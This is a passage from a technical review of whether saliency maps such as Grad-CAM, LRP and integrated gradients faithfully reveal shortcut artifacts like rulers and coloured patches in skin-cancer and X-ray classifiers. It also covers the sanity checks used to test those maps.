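Training with extra copies hardly changed any of the maps. This may accurately reflect the model, because the original images stayed in the training data and malignant images still had no patches, so a patch still perfectly predicted a benign lesion.

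The researchers also saw Grad-CAM apparently miss an artifact in a simpler experiment. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits, each with a grey square in one corner that measured 4 by 4 pixels and covered 2% of the image. The square's shade depended on the digit. When the shades were random at test time, accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 98.8% for a network trained without squares, so the first network clearly relied on the squares overall. In the researchers' example image, the input gradient and LIME highlighted the square but Grad-CAM did not. However, the network may not have relied on the square in that image.

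### Rulers

Rulers are a weaker shortcut than coloured patches. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or other measure in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. At those rates, about 23% of the lesions beside a ruler in their data were malignant, compared with 11% of all lesions.

Rieger and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps highlighted rulers in both the ordinary and the penalized network. The penalty covered only the coloured patches, so this result would be expected if both networks had learned to use rulers as a shortcut. Rieger and colleagues concluded that the networks "learnt to recognize and exploit" the correlation between rulers and diagnosis. Their only evidence is the maps, which could look the same if Grad-CAM highlighted rulers in any network, whether or not it used them.

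Nauta and colleagues found better evidence by accident. When they filled random ellipses to check their inpainting, a few covered ruler markings, and the predicted probability of malignancy dropped by at least 0.2. The classifier therefore seems to have treated those rulers as evidence of cancer, as Rieger and colleagues had suspected. But Nauta and colleagues found these cases by looking through the largest drops, so the cases don't show how often rulers affect the classifier's predictions.

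Attia and Mukherjee also report that maps highlight rulers, but they explain it differently. They trained EfficientNet-B4 on HAM10000 and made maps with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradient at each position instead of averaging them equally. They write that Grad-CAM++ "consistently highlights" the ruler in the upper right corner because it responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. If so, many of these highlights could be on rulers that the classifier doesn't rely on.

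They do not test this explanation. Their background experiments keep the lesion and replace everything around it with synthetic skin of various tones. The original network's predicted label changed in 19.8% of these image-tone combinations. Replacing the background removes the ruler along with the real skin, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Painting over only the ruler would test its effect.

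Attia and Mukherjee also give no figure to support "consistently". They don't report how many images contain rulers or what share of the attribution falls on them. Their nearest figure is that in 1,559 of 3,000 images (52%), more than 40% of the attribution lay in the image border, which they treat as a sign of bias. How strongly this suggests bias depends on the border's width. If the border took up 20% of the image on each side, as the margin does in a later step of their procedure, it would cover 64% of the image, and even a uniform map would exceed the 40% limit.

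Some of their Grad-CAM maps were also unstable when they added noise too faint for a person to see. For 744 of the 3,000 images (25%), the similarity between the maps before and after was below 0.7, where 1 means identical. A single map that highlights a ruler may therefore not be repeatable, even on practically the same image.

One study uses saliency maps to outline lesions, so it matters little there whether the ruler is a shortcut or just a prominent edge. The study sets the attribution to zero in the top-right corner of every map, across 30% of the height and 40% of the width (12% of the image). This step is unsuitable for an audit because it would hide a ruler in that corner whether or not the classifier relied on it, and would miss rulers elsewhere.

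### Is Grad-CAM too coarse for skin images?

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues dropped Grad-CAM as too coarse and doubted that occlusion is suited to classifying lesions as benign or malignant, but they presented no maps or scores for either method. Later results allow a partial test of both opinions.

The objection that Grad-CAM is too coarse holds for some artifacts and networks. Bissoto and colleagues used Inception-v4, whose last feature maps have 8 by 8 cells for a standard input of 299 by 299 pixels. A coloured patch a quarter as wide as the image is only two cells wide on that grid. At the same image size, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 18 by 18 cells, so the patch is four or five cells wide. This may partly explain why Rieger and colleagues, who used VGG16, could see patches on their maps. But Friedrich and colleagues, who also used VGG16, wrote that enlarging the Grad-CAM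 grid made precise interpretation impossible.

Grad-CAM can therefore be good enough to draw attention to a band-aid or ruler well away from the lesion, but the objection still applies to thin marks close to it. After Friedrich and colleagues trained the network to ignore coloured patches, one of their Grad-CAM maps highlighted dark corners, which they had not been looking for. They took this as a sign of another shortcut but did not test whether it was one.

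As an alternative to saliency maps, Bissoto and colleagues picked images with an obvious artifact and looked for the images that the network represented most similarly. For a picture with dark corners, the closest matches did not always have dark corners. The network seemed to respond to oval outlines, which could come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. Even with a finer grid, a saliency map might correctly highlight the dark corners in such an image, but the auditor would probably conclude that the network was responding to dark corners in particular. Removing every dark corner from the training data would leave the other ovals in place.

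### Occlusion and integrated gradients

Bissoto and colleagues objected to occlusion because blurring a region may have little or no effect on the prediction, and covering it with a solid colour may confuse the network with a pattern it has never seen. As noted earlier, a broad patch survives blurring, and a solid square can act like a sticker.

Filling the covered area with realistic skin avoids much of the trouble. Nauta and colleagues filled one random ellipse per image, in effect an occlusion test at a single position, and most of the fills barely changed the prediction. The test also identified rulers, which they had not set out to study. Occlusion may therefore suit skin images better than Bissoto and colleagues feared, if the auditor has a good inpainting network. A full map would need hundreds of fills per image, and nobody appears to have made such maps and scored them on rulers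 or band-aids.

There is even less evidence about integrated gradients. Attia and Mukherjee blank the ruler zone in both their integrated gradients and Grad-CAM++ maps, which suggests they thought either might highlight rulers, but they describe the highlighting only for Grad-CAM++. They also found that integrated gradients alone was much worse at outlining lesions than the two methods combined, but a map that outlines lesions badly may still be faithful if the network uses the background.

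Bissoto and colleagues have built a dataset suitable for testing either method. They chose training images that exaggerated the correlations between seven artifacts and the diagnosis, and test images in which those correlations were reversed. A ResNet-18 trained on these images had an AUC of 44.7% on the test set, slightly worse than guessing. When they replaced the background with an average image in both training and testing, the AUC rose to 62.4%. A network that performs this poorly probably relies on artifacts in many of the images, which would provide many cases for testing a saliency method. Researchers would still need an intervention test to establish which artifact affected the prediction in each image.

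The table lists the direct evidence for each artifact and method. No study in it gives a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

| Artifact | Method | Evidence that the classifier relies on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin marker, band-aid and ruler | LRP | Pasting the artifact lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points | Shares of 18.4%, 45.5% and 24.2%, without area shares (Pahde and colleagues) |
| Planted text, three uncorrected networks | LRP | The text lowers accuracy by 54 to 68 points | Shares of 38% to 76% (Pahde and colleagues) |
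| Planted text, EfficientNet-B0 after a-ClArC | LRP | The loss shrinks from 61 to 8 points | Share stays near 65% (Pahde and colleagues) |
| Planted text, VGG-16 after RRR | LRP | The loss shrinks only from 68 to 53 points | Share falls from 76% to 12% (Pahde and colleagues) |
| Coloured patch | Grad-CAM | Strong, but from a similar network that Nauta and colleagues trained | Highlighted in selected examples, and less after a penalty (Rieger and colleagues) |
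| Coloured patch | Input gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME | None for this network | 33%, 35% and 64% of patch pixels above the threshold (Friedrich and colleagues) |
| Ruler | Grad-CAM | A few inpainted rulers in a similar network (Nauta and colleagues) | Highlighted in selected examples (Rieger and colleagues) |
| Ruler | Grad-CAM++ | None | "Consistently" highlighted, without a count (Attia and Mukherjee) |
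| Ruler | Integrated gradients | None | Zone blanked, with no separate result (Attia and Mukherjee) |
| Ruler | Occlusion with realistic skin, one position per image | The occlusion is itself an intervention | Large drops in a few images, but no map (Nauta and colleagues) |

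## Does a highlighted artifact show that the model relies on it?

A highlighted artifact does not by itself show that the model relies on it. Researchers have built some networks that use a planted artifact and others that do not. Saliency maps highlighted visible artifacts in the networks that used them, but often almost as strongly in the networks that did not. The maps also largely failed to show when a network relied on a blurred background. These experiments used X-rays and everyday photographs, so the errors may be larger or smaller on skin images.

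*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a map as faithful if it identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. A map can therefore be unfaithful because it leaves out an influential region (a miss) or highlights one without substantial influence (a false alarm). Plausibility is how well a map matches what a person expects the model to use. It can conflict with faithfulness. If a classifier relies on rulers, for example, a faithful map will highlight them and should look wrong to a dermatologist.

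### Networks with a planted shortcut

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or recognize dog breeds. They added one of three signals to a single class of the training images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

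They tested reliance by intervention. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the planted class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to that class. A network counted as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three signals. A clean network's score could still change slightly without changing the predicted class, so a faint highlight on the tag would not always be an error.

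The team tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. They did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or LRP. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to compare each map with a reference map that highlighted only the planted signal. They counted values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

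### False alarms on visible artifacts

The table gives the similarity to the reference map for images with the hospital tag. The first number in each cell is for networks that relied on the tag and the second is for clean networks.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
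| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps contain some information about reliance, since the first number is higher in 11 of the 12 cells. But the differences are small, and an auditor usually has one classifier and no clean counterpart to compare it with. No single cut-off would work for all three tasks, because the gradient maps of the clean dog networks (0.76) matched the tag better than those of the hand networks that relied on it (0.65).

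Guided backpropagation found the tag more reliably than any other method in networks that used it, but it also produced the strongest false highlights in networks that did not. It would have ranked first if the comparison had included only networks that used the tag.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, extended the test to LRP. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some of which had a translucent watermark. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label. In a balanced version, half of each class had it. A third version had no watermarks.

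The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same correlation and 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both test sets.

But integrated gradients, LRP and three related methods gave the watermark about twice the average attribution per pixel in both groups, an enrichment of about 2. Between these two groups, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in enrichment, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained only 2% or 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no classifier, produced similar pictures.

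Enrichment was highest in the networks trained without watermarked images. Some of the attribution to the watermark may be correct, because it did affect these networks, lowering their AUC from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 when half the images had one. Clark and colleagues count the high enrichment as further evidence that the methods respond to conspicuous objects, but the balanced networks are the better test of false alarms because the watermark hardly changed their AUC.

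The researchers then reversed the colour coding so that darker pixels had higher values, though the photographs looked the same to a person. The epsilon version of LRP now gave less attribution to the area with the bright watermark than to the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. This fits the two methods' formulas, which can multiply by the pixel's value. With ordinary colour coding and a black baseline, both methods may therefore wrongly highlight dark ink and ruler ticks less often than a bright watermark.

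A similar test on skin images could use the classifier that Rane and colleagues trained without the microscope lens. They used it to look for false alarms in concept methods, which test for a named property such as "ruler" instead of highlighting pixels. Someone could make saliency maps for it too, after checking that adding the lens doesn't change its output.

### Misses on blur and on absent artifacts

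When a network relied on the blurred background, the maps barely resembled the reference. Similarity was 0.13 to 0.21 for the hand X-rays, 0.13 to 0.31 for the knees and 0.29 to 0.35 for the dogs. These networks had passed the same reliance test as those that used the tag. The size of the failure is uncertain, though, because a table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on the hand networks.

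Blur is hard to highlight for the same reason as overall brightness. The network may respond to a lack of sharp detail across a large area where no single pixel stands out. Even if a map highlighted the background, an auditor would probably look for an object in it. In skin images, similar artifacts include poor focus, a film of gel and the colour balance of one clinic's camera. Bissoto and colleagues suspected small differences of this kind when visible artifacts did not explain their results.

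A map can also miss an artifact that affected the prediction by being absent from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognize sheep by a patch planted in the training images and often classified sheep without the patch as cows. A Grad-CAM map of such a mistake cannot highlight the missing patch that caused it. A skin classifier that treats coloured patches as a sign of a benign mole could make the same kind of mistake on a mole without one, and the map would show only skin and lesion.

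For this reason, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected artifact and making maps for the class that the artifact predicts. An auditor can only do this if they already suspect the artifact, so saliency maps lose much of their advantage over intervention tests.

### What people concluded from the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some of the 200 received an explicit warning about possible shortcuts.

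Participants who saw only the predictions gave the shortcut classifier a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, with or without the warning, and gave the clean classifier a 4. The maps therefore made people somewhat more doubtful, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so most did not reject a classifier that depended on a planted signal.

The only group with a median of 2 had received the warning and seen results from TCAV, a concept method that measures how sensitive a class score is to a property the user names. Naming the property helps if it is the right one, but concept methods can also produce false positives. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) applied one such audit to 18 classifiers trained with shuffled labels, which should have learned no real link between a concept and a diagnosis. The audit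 still found statistically significant responses to the concepts.

### Can a computer read what people cannot?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested whether a second network, the detector, could predict from a saliency map whether the classifier behind it used a shortcut. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 classifiers with the shortcut and 100 without it. They then trained the detector on maps from 70 classifiers of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 60, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

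The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and the artifacts were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. With integrated gradients, the detector was right for 72% to 83% of maps of flat shapes and 99% to 100% of maps of three-dimensional scenes. It did well even on noise, which has no specific location.

These results are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Adebayo and colleagues measured whether the map resembled a picture of the artifact and whether people noticed a problem. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether the map contained any statistical trace of the shortcut, including traces that nobody can see. Their detector also learned from 140 labelled classifiers, all trained on the same task with the same possible artifact, whereas an auditor with one skin cancer classifier has no such training set.

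It is also unclear what the detector recognized. On the three-dimensional scenes, its accuracy was at least 98% for images that did not contain the artifact and did not belong to the class the artifact predicted. Even a perfect map would not show the artifact in those images. Networks trained on different data may differ in many small ways, and the detector may have used those differences to recognize the training data. That would be useful for screening, but an auditor would still not know which object caused the problem.

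Building such a detector for rulers would require training dozens of skin classifiers with and without a ruler shortcut. Pasting rulers into the audited classifier's test images is far less work and measures reliance directly.

However, Cardozo and colleagues fairly criticize the similarity scores. When they replaced the maps with random noise, the SSIM with the reference map was still 0.97, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found values close to zero for pairs of random images. The two teams probably scaled their maps differently, since SSIM contains constants that push the result towards 1 when pixel values are small. The gap between the two numbers in each cell of the table above is therefore more informative than either number alone.

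### Why the map and the behaviour can change separately

If maps tracked reliance closely, training a network to produce better maps should make it rely less on shortcuts. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this with synthetic images of clothing, not skin. The shortcuts included the coloured square, a matching type of background, and a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut agreed with the type of garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images.

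Two of the training methods constrained the gradient map. One penalized attribution outside the garment, and the other rewarded a close match between the map and the garment's outline. Two other methods changed the training images. One added copies that showed only the garment on a plain background, and the other hid the garment and trained the network to give an uncertain prediction.

Constraining the map raised attribution on the garment by up to 14 points but accuracy by at most 1.6. These gains are in different units, so they are not directly comparable. The reversed ranking of the methods is stronger evidence, because training on garment-only images raised accuracy the most but improved the maps less.

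The researchers also tested the networks on the garment alone and on the shortcut alone. Networks trained with the coloured square were more accurate on the square than on the garment, even when the two agreed in only half of the training images. Adding garment-only copies shifted this balance most reliably. It worked less well for the colour cast, because cutting out the garment does not remove a tint that covers it.

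An artifact can disappear from a saliency map while the model still relies on it. Suppose the melanoma score is S = x, where x is the amount of ink, from 0 to 1. With a full mark, x = 1, the derivative is 1 and the gradient map highlights the ink. Now suppose training penalizes this derivative and the network changes to S = min(1, 2x). At x = 1 the score is saturated, so the derivative is 0 and the ink disappears from the map, but removing the ink still lowers the score from 1 to 0.

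Occlusion would reveal the trick in this example because it removes the ink. In the clothing experiments, the improvement was clearest in gradient-based maps, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and was weaker and less consistent with occlusion, LIME and SHAP. One would expect this if the training had partly changed the gradients without changing what the network used. An auditor checking such a correction should therefore use a method unrelated to the one used in training, preferably an intervention test.

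The opposite can happen when a network learns to use other evidence but keeps responding internally to the artifact, as may have happened in the EfficientNet classifier corrected with a-ClArC. Also, accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the decision threshold. Suppose a sticker lowers the melanoma score by 2 points and the lesion raises it by 1, so the classifier calls a melanoma benign. If retraining raises the lesion's contribution to 3 points, the classifier gets the diagnosis right, but the sticker still lowers the score by 2 points and a faithful map should still highlight the sticker.

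Dembinsky and colleagues also scored the maps' faithfulness by removing pixels in order of attribution. If a map is faithful, removing the most highlighted pixels first should change the prediction sooner than removing the least highlighted first. In one case, training with all four methods together improved accuracy, reliance on the garment and the appearance of the maps, but lowered the faithfulness score. The researchers think the training shifted the maps towards the garment more than it shifted the network's behaviour.

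### Chest X-rays with a confounded view

The same separation occurs in medical images. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays taken from the front or the back of the patient. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view. In the test set, the correlation was reversed. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20, which is worse than guessing, as expected of a network that relied on the view.

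The team then tried several ways to make the network use the areas that radiologists had marked. ActDiff penalizes differences between the network's internal activations for the full image and for a copy with the pixels outside the marked area shuffled. GradMask penalizes gradients outside that area. A third approach simply trains on the shuffled copies. The table shows the AUC and the Jaccard index between the marked area and the same number of the map's brightest pixels, averaged over ten training runs.

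| Training | AUC | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but overlap fell for all three saliency methods. GradMask had the best overlap with the input gradient, although its AUC was no better than chance. Choosing between these two networks by their saliency maps would therefore have meant picking GradMask, the worse classifier.

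In a second task, the networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and the shortcut was the hospital that took the X-ray. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.73 and the gradient overlap from 0.40 to 0.62. Training on shuffled copies gave the highest AUC, 0.77, but barely changed the gradient overlap. So better maps sometimes accompany better behaviour but don't guarantee it.

One likely reason is that a confounder can affect the marked area itself. A different view or scanner changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders, so a network can use the shortcut while the map highlights only the lungs. Similarly, a clinic's camera tints both the lesion and the skin around it, so a classifier could be using the tint even when the map highlights only the lesion.

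Viviano and colleagues did find a strong link between overlap and AUC on artificial images, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner. Tests with planted squares and tags may therefore make saliency maps look more dependable than they are with the confounders found in hospitals.

### Judging a map by how well it covers the lesion

Many studies treat overlap with the lesion as a sign of a good map. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) correctly describes overlap with the annotated region in medical images as a measure of plausibility, but calls the share of attribution outside that region the "false positive attribution rate". If the classifier relies on a ruler outside the region, attribution on the ruler is a true positive. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that people asked to rate maps may similarly mark down a map for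 correctly highlighting a shortcut.

In *Med-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026) compared Grad-CAM's maps with those from their own method on HAM10000 images. They observed that Grad-CAM often highlighted background skin, lighting artifacts and fine hair, and objected that these regions are not diagnostic of the disease. That is true, but the classifier may still use them, and the study did not test this by removing the hair or correcting the lighting. If the classifier does respond to hair, Grad-CAM's maps were correct to include it, and a cleaner map would omit something the model relies on.

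Their own method trains a small network for each image to draw a mask. The mask should select as few pixels as possible while preserving the classifier's diagnosis and internal activations when the other pixels are blacked out. The masks look much like outlines of the lesion, which makes them plausible.

However, masking raised the classifier's average confidence from 75% to 93%. Suhail and colleagues present this as a strength, but the training directly rewards confidence in the original diagnosis. The increase also suggests that the surroundings affected the classifier's output. Either something outside the mask had lowered its confidence in the diagnosis, or the black fill and the shape of the mask raised it.

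A minimal mask can also leave out an artifact that the classifier relies on. If the lesion and a ruler would each be enough for a diagnosis of melanoma, the smallest mask needs to include only one of them. An auditor who saw a mask around the lesion would not learn that the classifier would also diagnose melanoma in a harmless mole beside a ruler.

Attia and Mukherjee check that a saliency map is stable before they use it to edit an image, but stability does not show that the model relies on the highlighted artifact either. A method that responds to sharp edges could highlight the same ruler every time, even if the model ignores it.

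A brain MRI study shows that coverage can be a misleading target. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify three types of tumour and to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps when they flipped or cropped the image. The share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%, and the brightest point fell on the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%.

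The new maps did not consistently outperform the old ones on three tests of faithfulness. When the researchers restored pixels to a blank image, starting with the most highlighted, the new maps did better (0.78 against 0.73). When they deleted pixels in the same order, the old maps did better (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better). When they removed whole regions, the old and new maps tied.

The original maps may have been accurate. The ordinary network classified pituitary tumours correctly about 95% of the time, although only 3% of its Grad-CAM attribution for them fell on the tumour. Earlier work had shown that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from the rest of the image, partly because different tumours appear in different slices of the brain. The network could have been using those cues.

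## Which sanity checks do saliency maps fail in medical imaging?

In a test on chest X-rays, each of eight saliency methods failed at least one of four checks. Some maps hardly changed when the researchers erased what the network had learned, and all eight methods located disease worse than networks trained to locate it. Critics have since shown that some failures depend on the task, the similarity measure or the passing threshold. A method can also pass the best-known check and still highlight a ruler that the classifier ignores.

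### Randomizing weights and shuffling labels

A map that explains a trained network should change once the network no longer knows anything. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test called cascading randomization:

1. Make a saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the map again.
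3. Randomize the layer before it as well, and continue until every weight in the network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, which shows which layers a map depends on.

The other test trains a network on shuffled labels. The network can memorize these labels, and in this test it reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but it cannot learn any real link between image and label. If its saliency maps look like those of a normally trained network, the maps do not show what the normal network learned about that link.

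The team ran the weight test on a large network for everyday photographs and on small ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It ran the label test on the small networks. The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Their maps stayed almost the same whichever weights the team randomized.

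Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird's outline was still visible after the team randomized several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative values were scrambled. The rank correlation between the original maps and those made after randomization dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when it was computed on signed values, but stayed higher on absolute values. An auditor who plots absolute values, as many programs do, could therefore mistake a randomized network's map for a real explanation.

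Many later studies measure the change with SSIM, which compares small windows at the same position in two maps, A and B:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a map's values in the window, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares pattern. The score for the whole map is the average over all windows. Maps with no structure in common score close to 0, so a low SSIM after randomization counts as a pass.

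Whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but when measured by SSIM, its maps for the photograph network stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

### Failures that come from the task

Handwritten digits are an unusual test case because the digit is the only thing in the picture. An untrained network responds to the digit and a trained network uses it, so a correct map highlights it for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation may have failed the sanity check for this reason. They suspect that photographs with a single centred object cause the same problem.

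To test this, they designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to pictures of digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. For the same picture, guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Neither map looked like the one for an untrained network. The method also passed when each image combined two photographs and only one determined the label.

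Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without similarity scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. The examples still show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. They also suggest a better check for skin images, since a picture of a lesion beside a ruler contains two objects. Researchers could train one network to diagnose the lesion and another to detect the ruler, then see whether the highlight moves from the lesion to the ruler.

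### Maps that trace edges

Some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a single-layer network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the ReLU units around it are active. In a uniform area these units are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value, but at an edge only some are active, so the value changes.

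For example, a ruler tick two pixels wide with brightness 0.1 might interrupt a row of skin pixels with brightness 0.7. For each pair of neighbouring pixels, the filter multiplies the left one by 0.5 and the right one by −0.3, which are arbitrary weights.

| Pair of neighbours | Filter output | ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, skin | 0.14 | Active |
| Skin, tick | 0.32 | Active |
| Tick, tick | 0.02 | Active |
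| Tick, skin | −0.16 | Inactive |

Most pixels belong to two active pairs, as the left pixel in one and the right pixel in the other, so their derivative is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The last pixel of the tick has only the −0.3 term, and the skin pixel next to it has only the 0.5 term. The map is therefore flat except at one edge of the tick, even though the network is untrained.

The highlight is technically correct for this network, because removing the tick would slightly change the network's score. The same outline on a trained classifier's map is misleading if an auditor concludes from it that the classifier has learned to use rulers.

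Integrated gradients can also trace objects because its formula includes each pixel's difference from the baseline, so outlines from the image appear in the map even if the gradients are random. With a skin-coloured baseline, ordinary skin receives almost no attribution, and only the lesion, ink, rulers and hair can stand out. This baseline avoids the misses on dark ink that a black one causes, but it makes the map more likely to highlight ink that the classifier ignores, especially if the auditor plots absolute values.

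### Eight methods on two chest X-ray tasks

Arun, Gaw and colleagues brought these checks to medicine in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), which a radiology journal published in 2021. They trained InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 classifiers to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on 10,675 X-rays and pneumonia on 14,863. The classifiers had AUCs between 0.889 and 0.936.

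The eight methods were the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them by the integrated gradients inside. The team applied four criteria:

- Localization: does the map highlight the disease that experts outlined?
- Randomization: does the map change when every weight becomes random?
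- Repeatability: do two separately trained copies of one architecture give similar maps for the same image?
- Reproducibility: do two different architectures give similar maps?

To measure localization, the researchers treated each pixel's attribution as a prediction that the pixel shows disease. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the experts' outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines the two over all cut-offs, and a perfect map scores 1.

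XRAI did best, with an AUPRC of 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia. Smoothed integrated gradients did worst, with 0.024 and 0.160. Networks trained on the experts' outlines or boxes reached 0.404 and 0.596.

The comparison with an average mask is stronger evidence against saliency maps, because only XRAI scored significantly higher than the mask. The mask is the average of the outlines in the training and validation images, so it is the same for every patient. It scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. For pneumonia, the SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients maps located the disease better when they came from an untrained network than from a trained one.

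None of this shows that the maps were unfaithful. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a classifier can use the tube as a shortcut. Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube may lie outside the outline. A map that correctly highlighted the tube would then score lower. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend dedicated networks for locating disease, but such a network cannot show what a separate classifier used.

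### How much change counts as a pass?

For the randomization check, Arun and colleagues set each method's pass mark at the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. A method passes if the map from the fully randomized network resembles the original less than the map of a different X-ray typically would.

| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM (pass mark) | Result | Pneumonia: SSIM (pass mark) | Result |
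|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.250 (0.239) | Fail | 0.173 (0.200) | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314) | Fail | 0.253 (0.315) | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (0.239) | Fail | 0.230 (0.212) | Fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 (0.501) | Fail | 0.324 (0.600) | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435) | Pass | 0.369 (0.542) | Pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631) | Fail | 0.723 (0.646) | Fail |
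| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359) | Pass | 0.234 (0.299) | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627) | Pass | 0.494 (0.564) | Pass |

Several methods passed or failed narrowly. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and the input gradient failed by 0.011, but scores varied much more than that between images. The results also conflict with those from 2018, in which the gradient passed and guided backpropagation failed. Here, guided backpropagation passed only after the researchers had randomized every layer.

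None of the 16 results in the table would fail under the threshold used in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023), which counts a map as changed if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99. The highest SSIM in the table is 0.814. The 0.99 threshold is based on when people perceive two images as the same.

SSIM also favours noisy maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a map of pure noise gets an almost perfect score. Noise has no covariance with the original map, so the second factor in the formula is close to zero. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so they pass more easily than smooth maps such as Grad-CAM's, whether or not they explain anything.

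Another objection applies when the later layers are randomized first. The early layers keep their trained weights and still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, and random later layers tend to pass strong signals on. If a unit receives two equal-sized groups of signals, one at least five times as strong as the other, the formula in Binder and colleagues gives a probability of at most about 6% that the weaker group contributes more under random weights. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure. This objection matters less for the table above, because those networks had no trained layers left.

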